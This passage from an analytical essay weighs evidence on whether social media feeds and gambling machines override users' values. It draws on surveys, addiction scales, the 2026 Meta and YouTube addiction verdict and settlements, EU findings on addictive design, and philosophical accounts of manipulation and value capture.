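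The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of social media who co-wrote the article, took the low figures to mean that young people don't much regret the basic functions of the internet. He expected far less regret if phones only let people send messages, watch films and search for videos, without personalized recommendations designed to hook them. YouTube doesn't fit this reading, because it recommends videos to each user, yet fewer people wished it away than any other product. In Ahmed and colleagues' small study, YouTube sessions had the highest average regret of any app (3.80 out of 7), and X sessions had some of the lowest (2.53). Young people may wish X away because they dislike its politics or its owner, and some may never have used it. Wishing that a platform didn't exist is therefore poor evidence that its design is compulsive.

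In a Harris Poll from March 2026, 25 percent of Gen Z (born from about 1997) wished TikTok had never existed, according to MediaPost's *Gen Z Is Always On TikTok, But They Don't Like It Anymore*. That is roughly half the 2024 figure, but the two polls may have worded the question differently or asked different people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is already nostalgic for TikTok*, reports that 43 percent found the app more mentally draining and that 79 percent of TikTok's Gen Z users missed its early days. They most often missed having fewer ads and brands. Wanting the old TikTok back is a grievance against the company, but a different one from finding the app too hard to put down.

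### Agreement about children, not adults

Most Republicans and most Democrats in the United States support restricting children's use of social media. Gottfried and Anderson (2026) found in *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* that 56 percent of adults supported such a ban, 21 percent opposed it and 23 percent weren't sure. Support was 59 percent among Republicans and 54 percent among Democrats, counting independents who lean toward each party. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters found a wider gap, with 73 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats in favor.

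Limits on how much time minors can spend on social media are more popular than a ban. In Pew's survey, overall support for limits was 78 percent, up from 69 percent in 2023. Support was nearly the same among Republicans (79 percent) and Democrats (78 percent), and lower among adults under 30 (68 percent). Gottfried and Anderson give no breakdown by religion. Support for time limits is more relevant to compulsion than support for a ban, because people can favor a ban to protect children from bullying or from strangers.

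Agreement about children doesn't carry over to adults, because even people who think adults should be free to ruin their own lives usually accept that someone should look after a twelve-year-old. Change Research (2026) asked 2,006 registered voters about banning social media on Sundays. Fifteen percent supported a ban for everyone, and 77 percent opposed it. Limiting the ban to people under 18 raised support to 25 percent, with 33 percent of Republicans and 17 percent of Democrats in favor. A Sunday ban is a crude measure with religious overtones, so voters who reject it may still dislike how feeds work. But the result suggests that many people who complain about their own phone use wouldn't want the government to restrict it.

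### What the public thinks of gambling machines

Thomas, Randle and colleagues (2017), in *Public attitudes towards gambling product harm and harm reduction strategies*, asked 500 people aged 16 to 88 in Victoria, Australia, to rate four kinds of gambling from 0 (not harmful at all) to 100 (extremely harmful).

| Kind of gambling | Average rating | Rated it 75 or more | Rated it 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
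| Casinos | 75.6 | 61% | 38% |
| Gambling machines | 74.7 | 59% | 36% |
| Betting on horses | 66.7 | 45% | 20% |
| Betting on sports | 66.5 | 45% | 21% |

The public sees a bigger difference between gambling machines and sports betting than there is in their rates of gambling disorder. In Wardle and colleagues' review, gambling problems were about as common among machine gamblers as among sports bettors. Familiarity with betting may explain some of the difference in public attitudes, since Victoria has a public holiday for a horse race.

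Participants who thought machines were the most harmful often blamed the design, calling the machines deceitful, mindless and addictive. One problem gambler believed that near misses kept players going, although this feature has some of the least convincing experimental evidence behind it. A woman who thought casinos were the most harmful wrote that it was easy to gamble more and stay longer there than planned. Her complaint resembles the regret that social media users report after spending more time than they intended.

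About 79 percent agreed that there should be fewer machines, and more than 80 percent wanted tighter regulation of them. The researchers offered no neutral answer and presented no opposing arguments. They also didn't ask whether people would ban machines or leave them alone, so the majority could include both people who want every machine gone and people who would be satisfied with closing a few venues. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2012 national survey in which 75 percent of Australians supported having gamblers name a betting limit before they play. Because players would choose their own limit, this proposal could appeal to people who dislike bans.

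The sample also greatly overrepresented problem gamblers, who made up 17 percent of it, and leaned toward educated and well-off people. The researchers didn't compare the views of regular players with everyone else's, though contented players have the most reason to defend the machines. Hostility to gambling isn't growing everywhere, either. Attitudes in Finland became more positive between 2011 and 2015, according to a study that Thomas and colleagues cite.

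Some gamblers exclude themselves by asking a venue or website to refuse their business for a set period. Like the people who kept time limits on their apps, they have decided in advance against some of their own future behavior, and they have also accepted the embarrassment of telling someone. Self-exclusion is better evidence about a gambler's values than a survey rating out of 100. But the number of self-exclusions is a poor estimate of how many gamblers want to stop, because some are ashamed to sign up, some don't know they can, and others sign up after one terrible night and soon regret it. The number also can't isolate the effect of machine design, because people exclude themselves from sports betting too.

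### The dispute over addiction

Many people describe their own heavy use as addiction. Researchers who try to measure this have mostly borrowed from the study of drugs and gambling. *Conceptualising social media addiction* lists the six symptoms they usually look for:

- salience, or being preoccupied with social media
- mood modification, or using it to escape bad feelings
- tolerance, or needing more of it to get the same effect
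- withdrawal, or distress when unable to use it
- relapse, or failed attempts to cut down
- conflict, or damage to work, relationships or other activities

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a common questionnaire, has one question for each of six symptoms. Researchers made it by replacing the word "Facebook" with "social media" in an older scale. The relapse question, given in *Measurement Invariance of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale Across Genders*, asks how often in the past year people tried to cut down without success. Answers run from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30. In *Hooked on virtual social life*, 5 percent of the sample scored 19 or higher, which the researchers counted as problematic use. A person can reach 19 by choosing the middle answer, 3, for five questions and 4 for the sixth.

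Critics object that several of these symptoms also describe harmless enthusiasm. A new father is preoccupied with his baby, and people often see friends to cheer themselves up. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* argues for dropping those two of the six symptoms. According to the British Psychological Society, Liam Satchell and colleagues made the point by using the same process that had produced the social media scales to build a questionnaire for addiction to offline friends. The society also notes that some of the social media scales class as many as a third of people as addicted. Worries of this sort predate social media, and *Beyond time spent online* traces academic discussion of "TV addiction" back to 1991.

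Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American Instagram users, as summarized in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Of these, 18 percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think that most heavy use is habit and that the news media encourage people to call it addiction. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

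Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) collected two psychologists' responses to a study with that finding. Natalia Martín-María pointed out that the participants were 44 years old on average, so the result may not hold for teenagers. Esther Rincón praised the study but said that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Such patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram, and the problem emerges during treatment for something else. Social media addiction has no official diagnosis, which makes it hard to say who is addicted. Jacqueline Nesi, an American psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm,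 and the wrong word for the great majority.

This dispute matters less to the question of values than its intensity suggests. Of the six symptoms, only relapse directly shows that a person wants to use social media less. Frankfurt's willing addict could have most of the others and be glad to be addicted, while someone with an ordinary habit may regularly resent it and still score far below 19. Even if Anderson and Wood are right that heavy use is mostly habit, the apps could still be overriding what many of their users want.

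### Borrowed guilt and missing complaints

Anderson and Wood's work is more troubling for polls about overuse. In a second study, of 824 Instagram users, they prompted some people to think of their use as an addiction. After a few minutes of reflection, those people felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more, though the use itself was the same. Years of alarming headlines could have had a similar effect on the 53 percent who tell Pew they spend too much time on their phones.

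Guilt learned from others probably can't explain all of the complaints. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, about 80 percent of the variation in regret was between different sessions of the same person, and about 20 percent was between people. Someone who had just learned to feel bad about social media would be more likely to regret every session. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment also gave up money to keep their time limits, which few would do just to repeat what they had read in a newspaper.

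Missing complaints are harder to correct for. A man who is content with his evenings on TikTok will answer "about right", and so will a man who has stopped caring about everything he used to do in the evenings. David, the British gambler who tore up his list of ambitions, might have given the same answer that day. Martín-María notes that people with substance addictions may take a long time to realize they have a problem, or never realize it. Polls can therefore detect products that override people's values, but they will tend to miss the ones that have changed those values most.

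Pollsters could look for changes in values by asking the same teenagers every few years what they most want to do with their time, without mentioning phones. They would have to compare heavy users with similar teenagers who used social media less, since teenagers' ambitions change anyway.

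## Company documents, diagnoses, court cases and laws

Some institutions have had to judge these products without waiting for better surveys. Psychiatrists have decided which kinds of heavy use to call a disorder, a jury has decided whether two companies harmed a user, and governments have decided what companies may offer and to whom. Their decisions are evidence of how far people with different outlooks agree, because a committee, a jury or a coalition of states has to settle on one answer. But each institution answered a narrower question than whether a product corrupts anyone's values.

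### What the diagnostic manuals recognize

Doctors mostly rely on two diagnostic manuals: the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5, published in 2013, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which took effect in 2022. Both include gambling disorder. Earlier American editions grouped it with conditions such as compulsive stealing, but DSM-5 moved it to the chapter on drug and alcohol addiction. ICD-11 also recognizes gaming disorder, for video games, while DSM-5 lists internet gaming only as a condition that needs more research. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media use, but ICD-11 has a residual category for other addictive behaviors that a doctor could use to record a very serious case.

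DSM-5 lists nine signs of gambling disorder, and a diagnosis requires at least four within a year. One sign is repeatedly trying and failing to cut down. Because any four are enough, a man could qualify by thinking about gambling constantly, gambling when he feels low, chasing his losses and lying to his wife, without ever wanting to stop. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show that someone rejects his own gambling.

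ICD-11 comes closer to addressing values. It requires that the person has lost some control over gambling, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and carries on despite the harm. The second requirement almost describes David and his torn-up list of ambitions. But a woman who spends every evening at the machines and still cares more about her children would also meet it. Both manuals classify the patient, not the product, so a doctor can diagnose gambling disorder without deciding whether the machine's design, the patient's depression or a bad divorce started it.

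### The Los Angeles trial

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the first of about 2,000 linked lawsuits against social media companies. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court called K.G.M. and the lawyers called Kaley. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports that she joined Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

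Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it hard to hold platforms liable for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the design of the companies' products. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, which alter a user's face in photographs, had turned the apps into a "digital casino".

Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She found it hard to concentrate in class because all she wanted was to be on her feeds, and she withdrew from her friends and family. Her account could describe apps that overrode what she cared about or apps that changed it. Her age makes it especially hard to tell which, because she started at 6, before she had settled adult priorities that the apps could override or that her later wishes could be compared with. The companies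 blamed other parts of her life, citing medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. They also pointed out that her therapist had never noted social media as a factor in her problems.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the damages as $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta must pay 70 percent of the compensation, for a total of $4.2 million, and YouTube must pay $1.8 million in total.

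Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems, and whether defective design had caused her distress. They didn't have to find a sole cause or decide whether what she cared about had changed. Still, the verdict implies that the jurors thought her use was compulsive and that design was partly responsible, so it comes closer to a finding of designed compulsion than any other decision in this field.

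The suit also accused the companies of failing to warn her about the risks. A clear warning would have met that complaint without changing any features. The complaint is about missing information, so it fits Becker and Murphy's addict, who plans well if she knows the facts, better than it fits a child who knows the risks and can't stop.

Common Dreams reports that the jurors also found malice and fraud, which made punitive damages possible. In California, malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the finding doesn't mean that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt her. The verdict also did not have to be unanimous, because a civil jury in California needs only nine of its twelve members to agree.

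The verdict isn't final. In June the trial judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube followed within a week. A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether another jury would reach the same conclusion, but Meta settled during jury selection on October 30. Snap settled three days later, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

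News reports often mention Kaley's case together with a much larger verdict from the day before. A jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect children from sexual predators on them. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, an average of $5,000 each. That verdict concerned deception and sexual predators, and didn't depend on whether Instagram is hard to stop using. A New Mexico court addressed compulsive use more directly in August, when it ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and capped under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

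### What the internal messages prove

Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal company documents. In one message, an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers", and added that people were binging on the app so much that they could no longer feel the reward. According to a strategy memo, a company hoping to win over teenagers had to bring them "in as tweens", meaning before they turned 13. Michigan Public attributes this memo to Meta, but Common Dreams attributes it to YouTube. According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

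Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they felt it was giving them a bad experience. His question relies on the revealed preference assumption. But people may keep using such a product on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, or because their friends use it, like many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied. The question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks Instagram is worthless to most of its users, but it is a weak answer to a user who says she tried to stop.

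Internal documents are unusually good evidence that designers chose a feature because it prolongs use, since companies rarely discuss this so frankly in public. They are weaker evidence that the feature makes it hard to stop. The memo about tweens shows that somebody wanted to recruit children, which many people will find objectionable on its own, but it doesn't show that those children couldn't put the app down. The "pushers" message is about difficulty stopping, but it is one employee's opinion. It also mentions a "reward deficit disorder", which is in neither diagnostic manual.

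Lawyers also choose the most damaging messages from everything a company hands over. An employee who thought Instagram was harmless fun had no reason to write a memo about it. A company whose employees never put worries about addiction in writing wouldn't necessarily be safer.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave similar evidence in a later trial in Oakland. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports his testimony that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental health. He told the jury that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down. Slot machine designers told Schüll much the same about time on device. Such testimony fairly securely establishes the incentive to prolong use, but it doesn't show how many people would have stopped if the product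 had made stopping easier.

### Meta's settlement with the states

A group of American states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of using features that encouraged excessive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. In June 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to decide the case without a trial because the two sides disagreed on the facts about deception and harmful design. The trial began in Oakland on August 18. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta then settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

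Most of the restrictions apply by default to users under 18. The table lists the main ones, as described in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

| Subject | What Meta must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours in total on its platforms | Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more don't count |
| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging still works |
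| Notifications | Send none from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Security notices, and messages during school hours |
| Likes | Hide the number of likes on all posts | A parent can restore it |
| Long sessions | Interrupt at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | None for teenagers in general |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows | The teenager or a parent has to choose it |

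A teenager needs a parent's approval to loosen the time limit or the night block, whereas the adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set their own limits. The restrictions on teenagers enforce adults' judgment about them. A fifteen-year-old who hits the two-hour limit may resent it completely, so the limit isn't evidence of what she endorses.

Rogers approved the settlement on August 26, and it took effect the next day. Meta has until late December to introduce the interruptions and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 for the daily limit and the night block. Evidence on whether these measures work will take longer. Florida and New Mexico are not part of the agreement, which makes them a useful comparison.

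If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, the daily limit drops to one hour per app and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the money also depends on the rivals joining and on other conditions. This design is sensible because people who quit one app readily move to another, and a teenager who loses her feed at 10 p.m. misses much less if everyone in her class loses theirs too.

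The settlement with Meta is the broadest agreement that American institutions have reached on this subject. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a bipartisan coalition of states, from Massachusetts and New York to Alabama and Wyoming. Sunstein's account of how people can agree on a result for different reasons fits it well. One attorney general may have joined to support parents' authority, another to punish a company for lying, and a third to protect children's privacy. But each state also had money to gain, so even one that doubted the theory of addictive design had a good reason to sign. Virginia alone expects $353 million.

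Meta's decision to settle is even weaker evidence. The company denies the allegations, and the agreement sets no legal standard outside the participating states. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. If its lawyers had seen even a 2 percent chance of a $1 trillion penalty, the expected cost would have been $20 billion, more than the settlement, so a company convinced of its innocence might still have paid.

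### Europe's case against engagement

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's Digital Services Act, has gone further than any American court in criticizing how feeds work. It has announced three sets of findings about design and recommendations since February 2026.

| Date | Platform | What the Commission objects to | What it wants changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations | Infinite scroll that switches off over time, effective breaks, a different recommender system |
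| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | The same four features | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, less engagement-oriented recommendations |
| November 6 | TikTok | A feed that keeps showing people more of the same, even about sadness or body image | More weight on users' explicit preferences, no reliance on viewing time, more accessible controls |

All three sets of findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. It can then fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

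The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may weaken their self-control. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. The Commission also thinks TikTok's screen-time tools fail because users can easily dismiss them. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study often extended their screen-time limits, but they still cut down.

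The alleged breach is narrower than this language suggests. The act requires very large platforms to assess certain risks, including risks to users' well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A company could break this rule even if no one proves that a particular user was hooked. The act does not define addiction, so the Commission and the courts will have to decide how much evidence of it the law requires. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the findings against Meta have a contestable legal basis and make more sense as strategy and symbolism.

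The November findings are the most directly relevant to values. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users say they want. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

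But the Commission describes harm to mental health. It objects to endless weight-loss videos because they may make a vulnerable viewer ill, and it makes no claim about endless cooking videos that leave a healthy viewer caring about nothing else. Relying on users' explicit preferences would also fix only part of the problem, since participants in Milli and colleagues' study seemed to endorse some of the hostility in their feeds.

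The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that would cover addictive design among other practices, and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The plan shows that officials consider addictive design a problem. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, so we don't yet know what they will accept as law.

### Bad science and free speech

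Critics of the American verdicts object on scientific and legal grounds. Throughout Kaley's trial, the companies maintained that nobody had proved that social media causes mental illness. Researchers disagree about how to measure social media addiction, and the largest deactivation trials found only small average improvements in mood. But a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people, so these trials don't show whether the jury was right. No experiment could show how Kaley would have fared without Instagram, so the jurors had to rely on witnesses to separate the effects of the apps from those of an unhappy home.

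This dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety, which are separate from whether people can stop. A user may be cheerful and still spend three hours a night on something she has resolved to give up. Proof that Instagram never made anyone depressed would seriously undermine Kaley's verdict, but it would not affect the evidence from optional time limits.

The legal objection is that nobody can separate a platform's design from the posts it displays. Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for Meta, argues this in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted or sue, and concludes that the features do harm only through what users post, which Section 230 was meant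 to protect. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who regards a platform's settings as editorial decisions about how to present other people's content and says the line between design and publishing "seems illusory".

If they are right, the danger extends far beyond Meta, because search engines rank results, email services filter spam, and even a small forum has to put its posts in some order. A plaintiff could call any of these choices a defective design, and a hobbyist who runs a forum, unlike Meta, could not afford the lawsuit.

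The paint example shows that a design can't hook people without appealing content, but not that the design adds nothing. A slot machine that never paid out would hook nobody either, yet few people would conclude that its sounds and speed are irrelevant. The better test is to keep the posts the same and change the feature. Autoplay and notifications would pass that test fairly easily, because a company can switch them off without considering what any video is about.

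Goldman's objection is much stronger for ranking. A recommender system chooses which posts a person sees, so a court that punishes a company for showing too many sad videos is punishing the decision to show them. The Commission's November findings raise the same difficulty, and the beauty filters in Kaley's case fall somewhere in between. Even a neutral time limit keeps a teenager from reading the news late at night.

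American judges have so far mostly sided with the plaintiffs. The judge in Kaley's case allowed her claims because they concerned product design. PPC Land reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April that Section 230, a 1996 law, does not bar that state's design claims against Meta, and that a federal judge ruled in August that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. Higher courts may disagree, depending on how they interpret Section 230 and the Constitution. A court could overturn all these verdicts on free-speech grounds without doubting that the features are compulsive.

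### Rules for children, licenses for adults

Australia has taken the simplest approach, an age limit. Since December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, even if their parents consent. By August 2026, Meta had removed access from 756,000 accounts that it judged to belong to children under 16. The law is still in force. It doesn't restrict particular features, so users can have the same infinite scroll as adults once they turn 16. Defining "social media" is also difficult, which could make such bans ineffective or even counterproductive, according to a 2025 post on Verfassungsblog.

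Meta's settlement and the New Mexico time limit also protect only minors. The European proceedings are the main exception. The Commission's findings concern users in general, with special attention to minors and vulnerable adults, and its proposed changes to autoplay and infinite scroll would affect adults too. Where the Commission asks only for a different default, adults could presumably turn both features back on, and that choice would be fairly good evidence of what they want.

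Governments treat gambling machines in much the same way. They generally forbid children to play, license companies to offer the machines to adults, and tax the companies on what those adults lose. Most of Australia allows gambling machines in pubs and clubs, though the country bars fifteen-year-olds from having Instagram accounts. Officials may license a machine they consider harmful because the state needs the revenue and may expect players to go to illegal operators otherwise. Licenses also come with conditions, such as Britain's maximum stakes and Norway's loss limits. But a government that was sure these machines corrupted most users' values would struggle to justify licensing them.

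To hold a British license, an online gambling company must take part in a national self-exclusion scheme. An adult who wants to stop gambling can register once, and every licensed company must then refuse their bets for the period they chose, even if they change their mind. The rule gives the gambler's earlier decision priority over the later one, and officials can enforce it without judging whether gambling is wrong.

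## Arguments over where the agreement stops

A self-exclusion scheme can work without anyone explaining why it is wrong to lure a gambler back. Philosophers have tried to explain why, and whether feeds wrong their users in the same way. Most of the case for calling these designs corrupting comes from four of their accounts. Of these, only Nguyen's theory of value capture is mainly about changes in what people value, and it fits slot machines worst.

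### What the watched video reveals

Brown starts from how little a recommender learns when someone watches a video. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or a bright image may have caught his eye even though he thinks the video is a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or his wife may have started talking to him. Brown lists six such explanations and points out that software can't distinguish them using only behavioral data. Brown also doubts that pausing for a few seconds at something flashy counts as a decision.

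Users in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) were also confused about how their actions affected what their feeds showed them next. They wanted to be able to "like" a post without being shown more of the same, and one idea was a slider that would let people react to posts "incognito", with no effect on their feeds.

Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate second-order desires. This is a claim about overridden values, since the man still wishes he were reading or asleep. But Brown's argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Software that can't detect a wish may still satisfy it, because behavior carries some information about what people want. In Milli and colleagues' study, Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. Brown's argument does show that a platform relying on behavior alone could frustrate its users without detecting it.

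### Harm, insult and exploitation

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2021) argue that companies wrong people who are addicted to social media by harming, insulting and exploiting them. They stress that spending a lot of time on social media doesn't by itself make someone addicted.

Bhargava and Velasquez explain the harm using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities that every person is entitled to. These include health, friendship and practical reason, which is the ability to form a view of a good life and plan for it. The insult is that feeds, unlike cigarettes, adapt to each user to hold them longer, so people help to addict themselves. Bhargava and Velasquez consider this worse than the insult in paternalism, because a paternalist implies that you don't know what is good for you, while a company that treats people this way implies that your good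 doesn't matter. The company also exploits its users by profiting from their cravings. Recovering users can hardly avoid the internet the way a former gambler can avoid casinos.

Social media also has large benefits, but Bhargava and Velasquez reply that companies could provide most of them without infinite scroll or unpredictable rewards. Their reply is good for infinite scroll but weaker for recommendations, because the software that holds people's attention also finds things they are glad to see.

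Much of their evidence of harm is from correlations and small trials, and the much larger trials in 2020 found only small average gains in mood from leaving a platform. Those trials mostly involved ordinary users, though, so they can't rule out serious harm to addicts. These arguments are mainly about people whose values a product overrides, and none of them depends on anyone's values having changed. The argument about insult also doesn't apply to a slot machine that offers every player the same game.

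### Influence that people can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, usually through a weakness in how that person decides. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option. Suppose a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him openly, so they aren't manipulating him. Other friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them and don't tell him why. These friends are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

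By this standard, autoplay is probably not manipulative. Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which Susser and colleagues compare to the way Netflix queues episodes. They don't find Uber's practice obviously manipulative, because drivers understand what is happening. A leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, described detecting when teenagers felt like failures. Susser and colleagues say that targeting advertisements at such moments would clearly be manipulation, though Facebook denied doing it. Losses disguised as wins also look manipulative if designers meant players to misread them.

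A definition of manipulation that requires intention is hard to apply to feeds, because software can discover a person's weak points without anyone planning it, as Wei Dai feared. Klenk's definition in *Rethinking Manipulation* handles this better. Klenk considers influence manipulative when it is indifferent to reasons, meaning that the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to people. A feed ranked by predicted engagement easily fits this definition, but so does a catchy advertising jingle, so the definition may be too broad.

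Manipulation and value corruption can occur separately. The friends who posted the articles helped the drinker live by his own values, while the friends with the martinis may have openly overridden them. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also objects that experiments are needed to establish whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. Evidence that a company hid its influence does not establish how much control its users lost.

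### When a score takes over

Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) comes closest to describing a change in values. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. The paper opens with a couple on vacation in Europe who skipped the opera and canceled dinners with a friend because they hadn't met the step goals on their fitness trackers. In another example, a person joins Twitter to have fun and meet people, and ends up caring more about likes and followers. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen making the same point about technologies and institutions in general.

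Some captured people describe their values differently than before, but others are harder to spot. Nguyen imagines an academic who would still say that she cares about truth and wisdom, but who now judges each article by how often people cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture. It falls between overriding values and changing them, because she states the same values but applies a different standard when she acts on them. A survey of her values would not detect the capture, and she might feel no conflict.

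Nguyen's best evidence comes from American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that after a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake and spent less effort working out what they wanted from a legal education. The evidence about likes is weaker. Lindström and colleagues showed that people post sooner when they get more likes, but didn't show that people had come to prefer likes to friends.

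Slot machines fit the theory badly. They display a score in credits, but the players Schüll met in the machine zone had largely stopped caring about it.

### People choose this

Economists who rely on revealed preference object to all four accounts. They argue that people return to these products day after day although they could do something else, so critics who claim to know what users really want should explain how they know.

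The economist Amartya Sen answered this in the 1970s, and Brown retells the argument. A smoker lighting a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Both look the same to an observer, so finding out what the smoker prefers requires other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

A defender of feeds can reply that complaints are weak evidence of what people want. Brown concedes that many people ignore the controls that platforms already provide. Someone who says she wants a better feed but never uses the button to see fewer posts of a certain kind may not want it very much. This reply is strong against people who only complain, but it is weaker when users don't understand how their actions affect the feed, as in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, because people can't express a preference through a choice whose effects they don't know.

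The reply that observers should respect people's choices fails for people who exclude themselves from casinos or pay to keep a time limit. Those are choices too, and the reply gives observers no way to decide which of two conflicting choices to respect.

### The freedom to waste an evening

Another objection is that adults are entitled to spend their time and money badly. Bhargava and Velasquez quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's description of paternalist policies as telling citizens they are "too stupid to run their lives". An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics center, makes a similar objection to state limits on social media and gaming, citing the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville's warning against letting the state become the steward of people's interests. The essay treats compulsive use as a symptom of people's difficulty in relating to others and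 finding their place in the world.

A libertarian can believe that a casino degrades its regular customers and still oppose closing it, because someone can defend people's freedom to use a product without thinking it is good for them. This point is of limited use to critics, though, because a widely agreed case depends on libertarians agreeing about what the casino does to people, and many of them will decline to judge how someone else should live.

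The objection is also much weaker when the user has asked for help. Offering her a time limit or enforcing a ban she requested implies nothing about her intelligence, unless she later wants to lift the restriction and can't.

### Players who want to disappear

Some players want the absorption that critics complain about. Bhargava and Velasquez rely on the usual six symptoms of addiction, which include mood modification, so the relief a player comes for counts as evidence that she is addicted. A defender of slot machines can fairly ask why relief from playing one counts as a symptom when relief from reading a novel does not.

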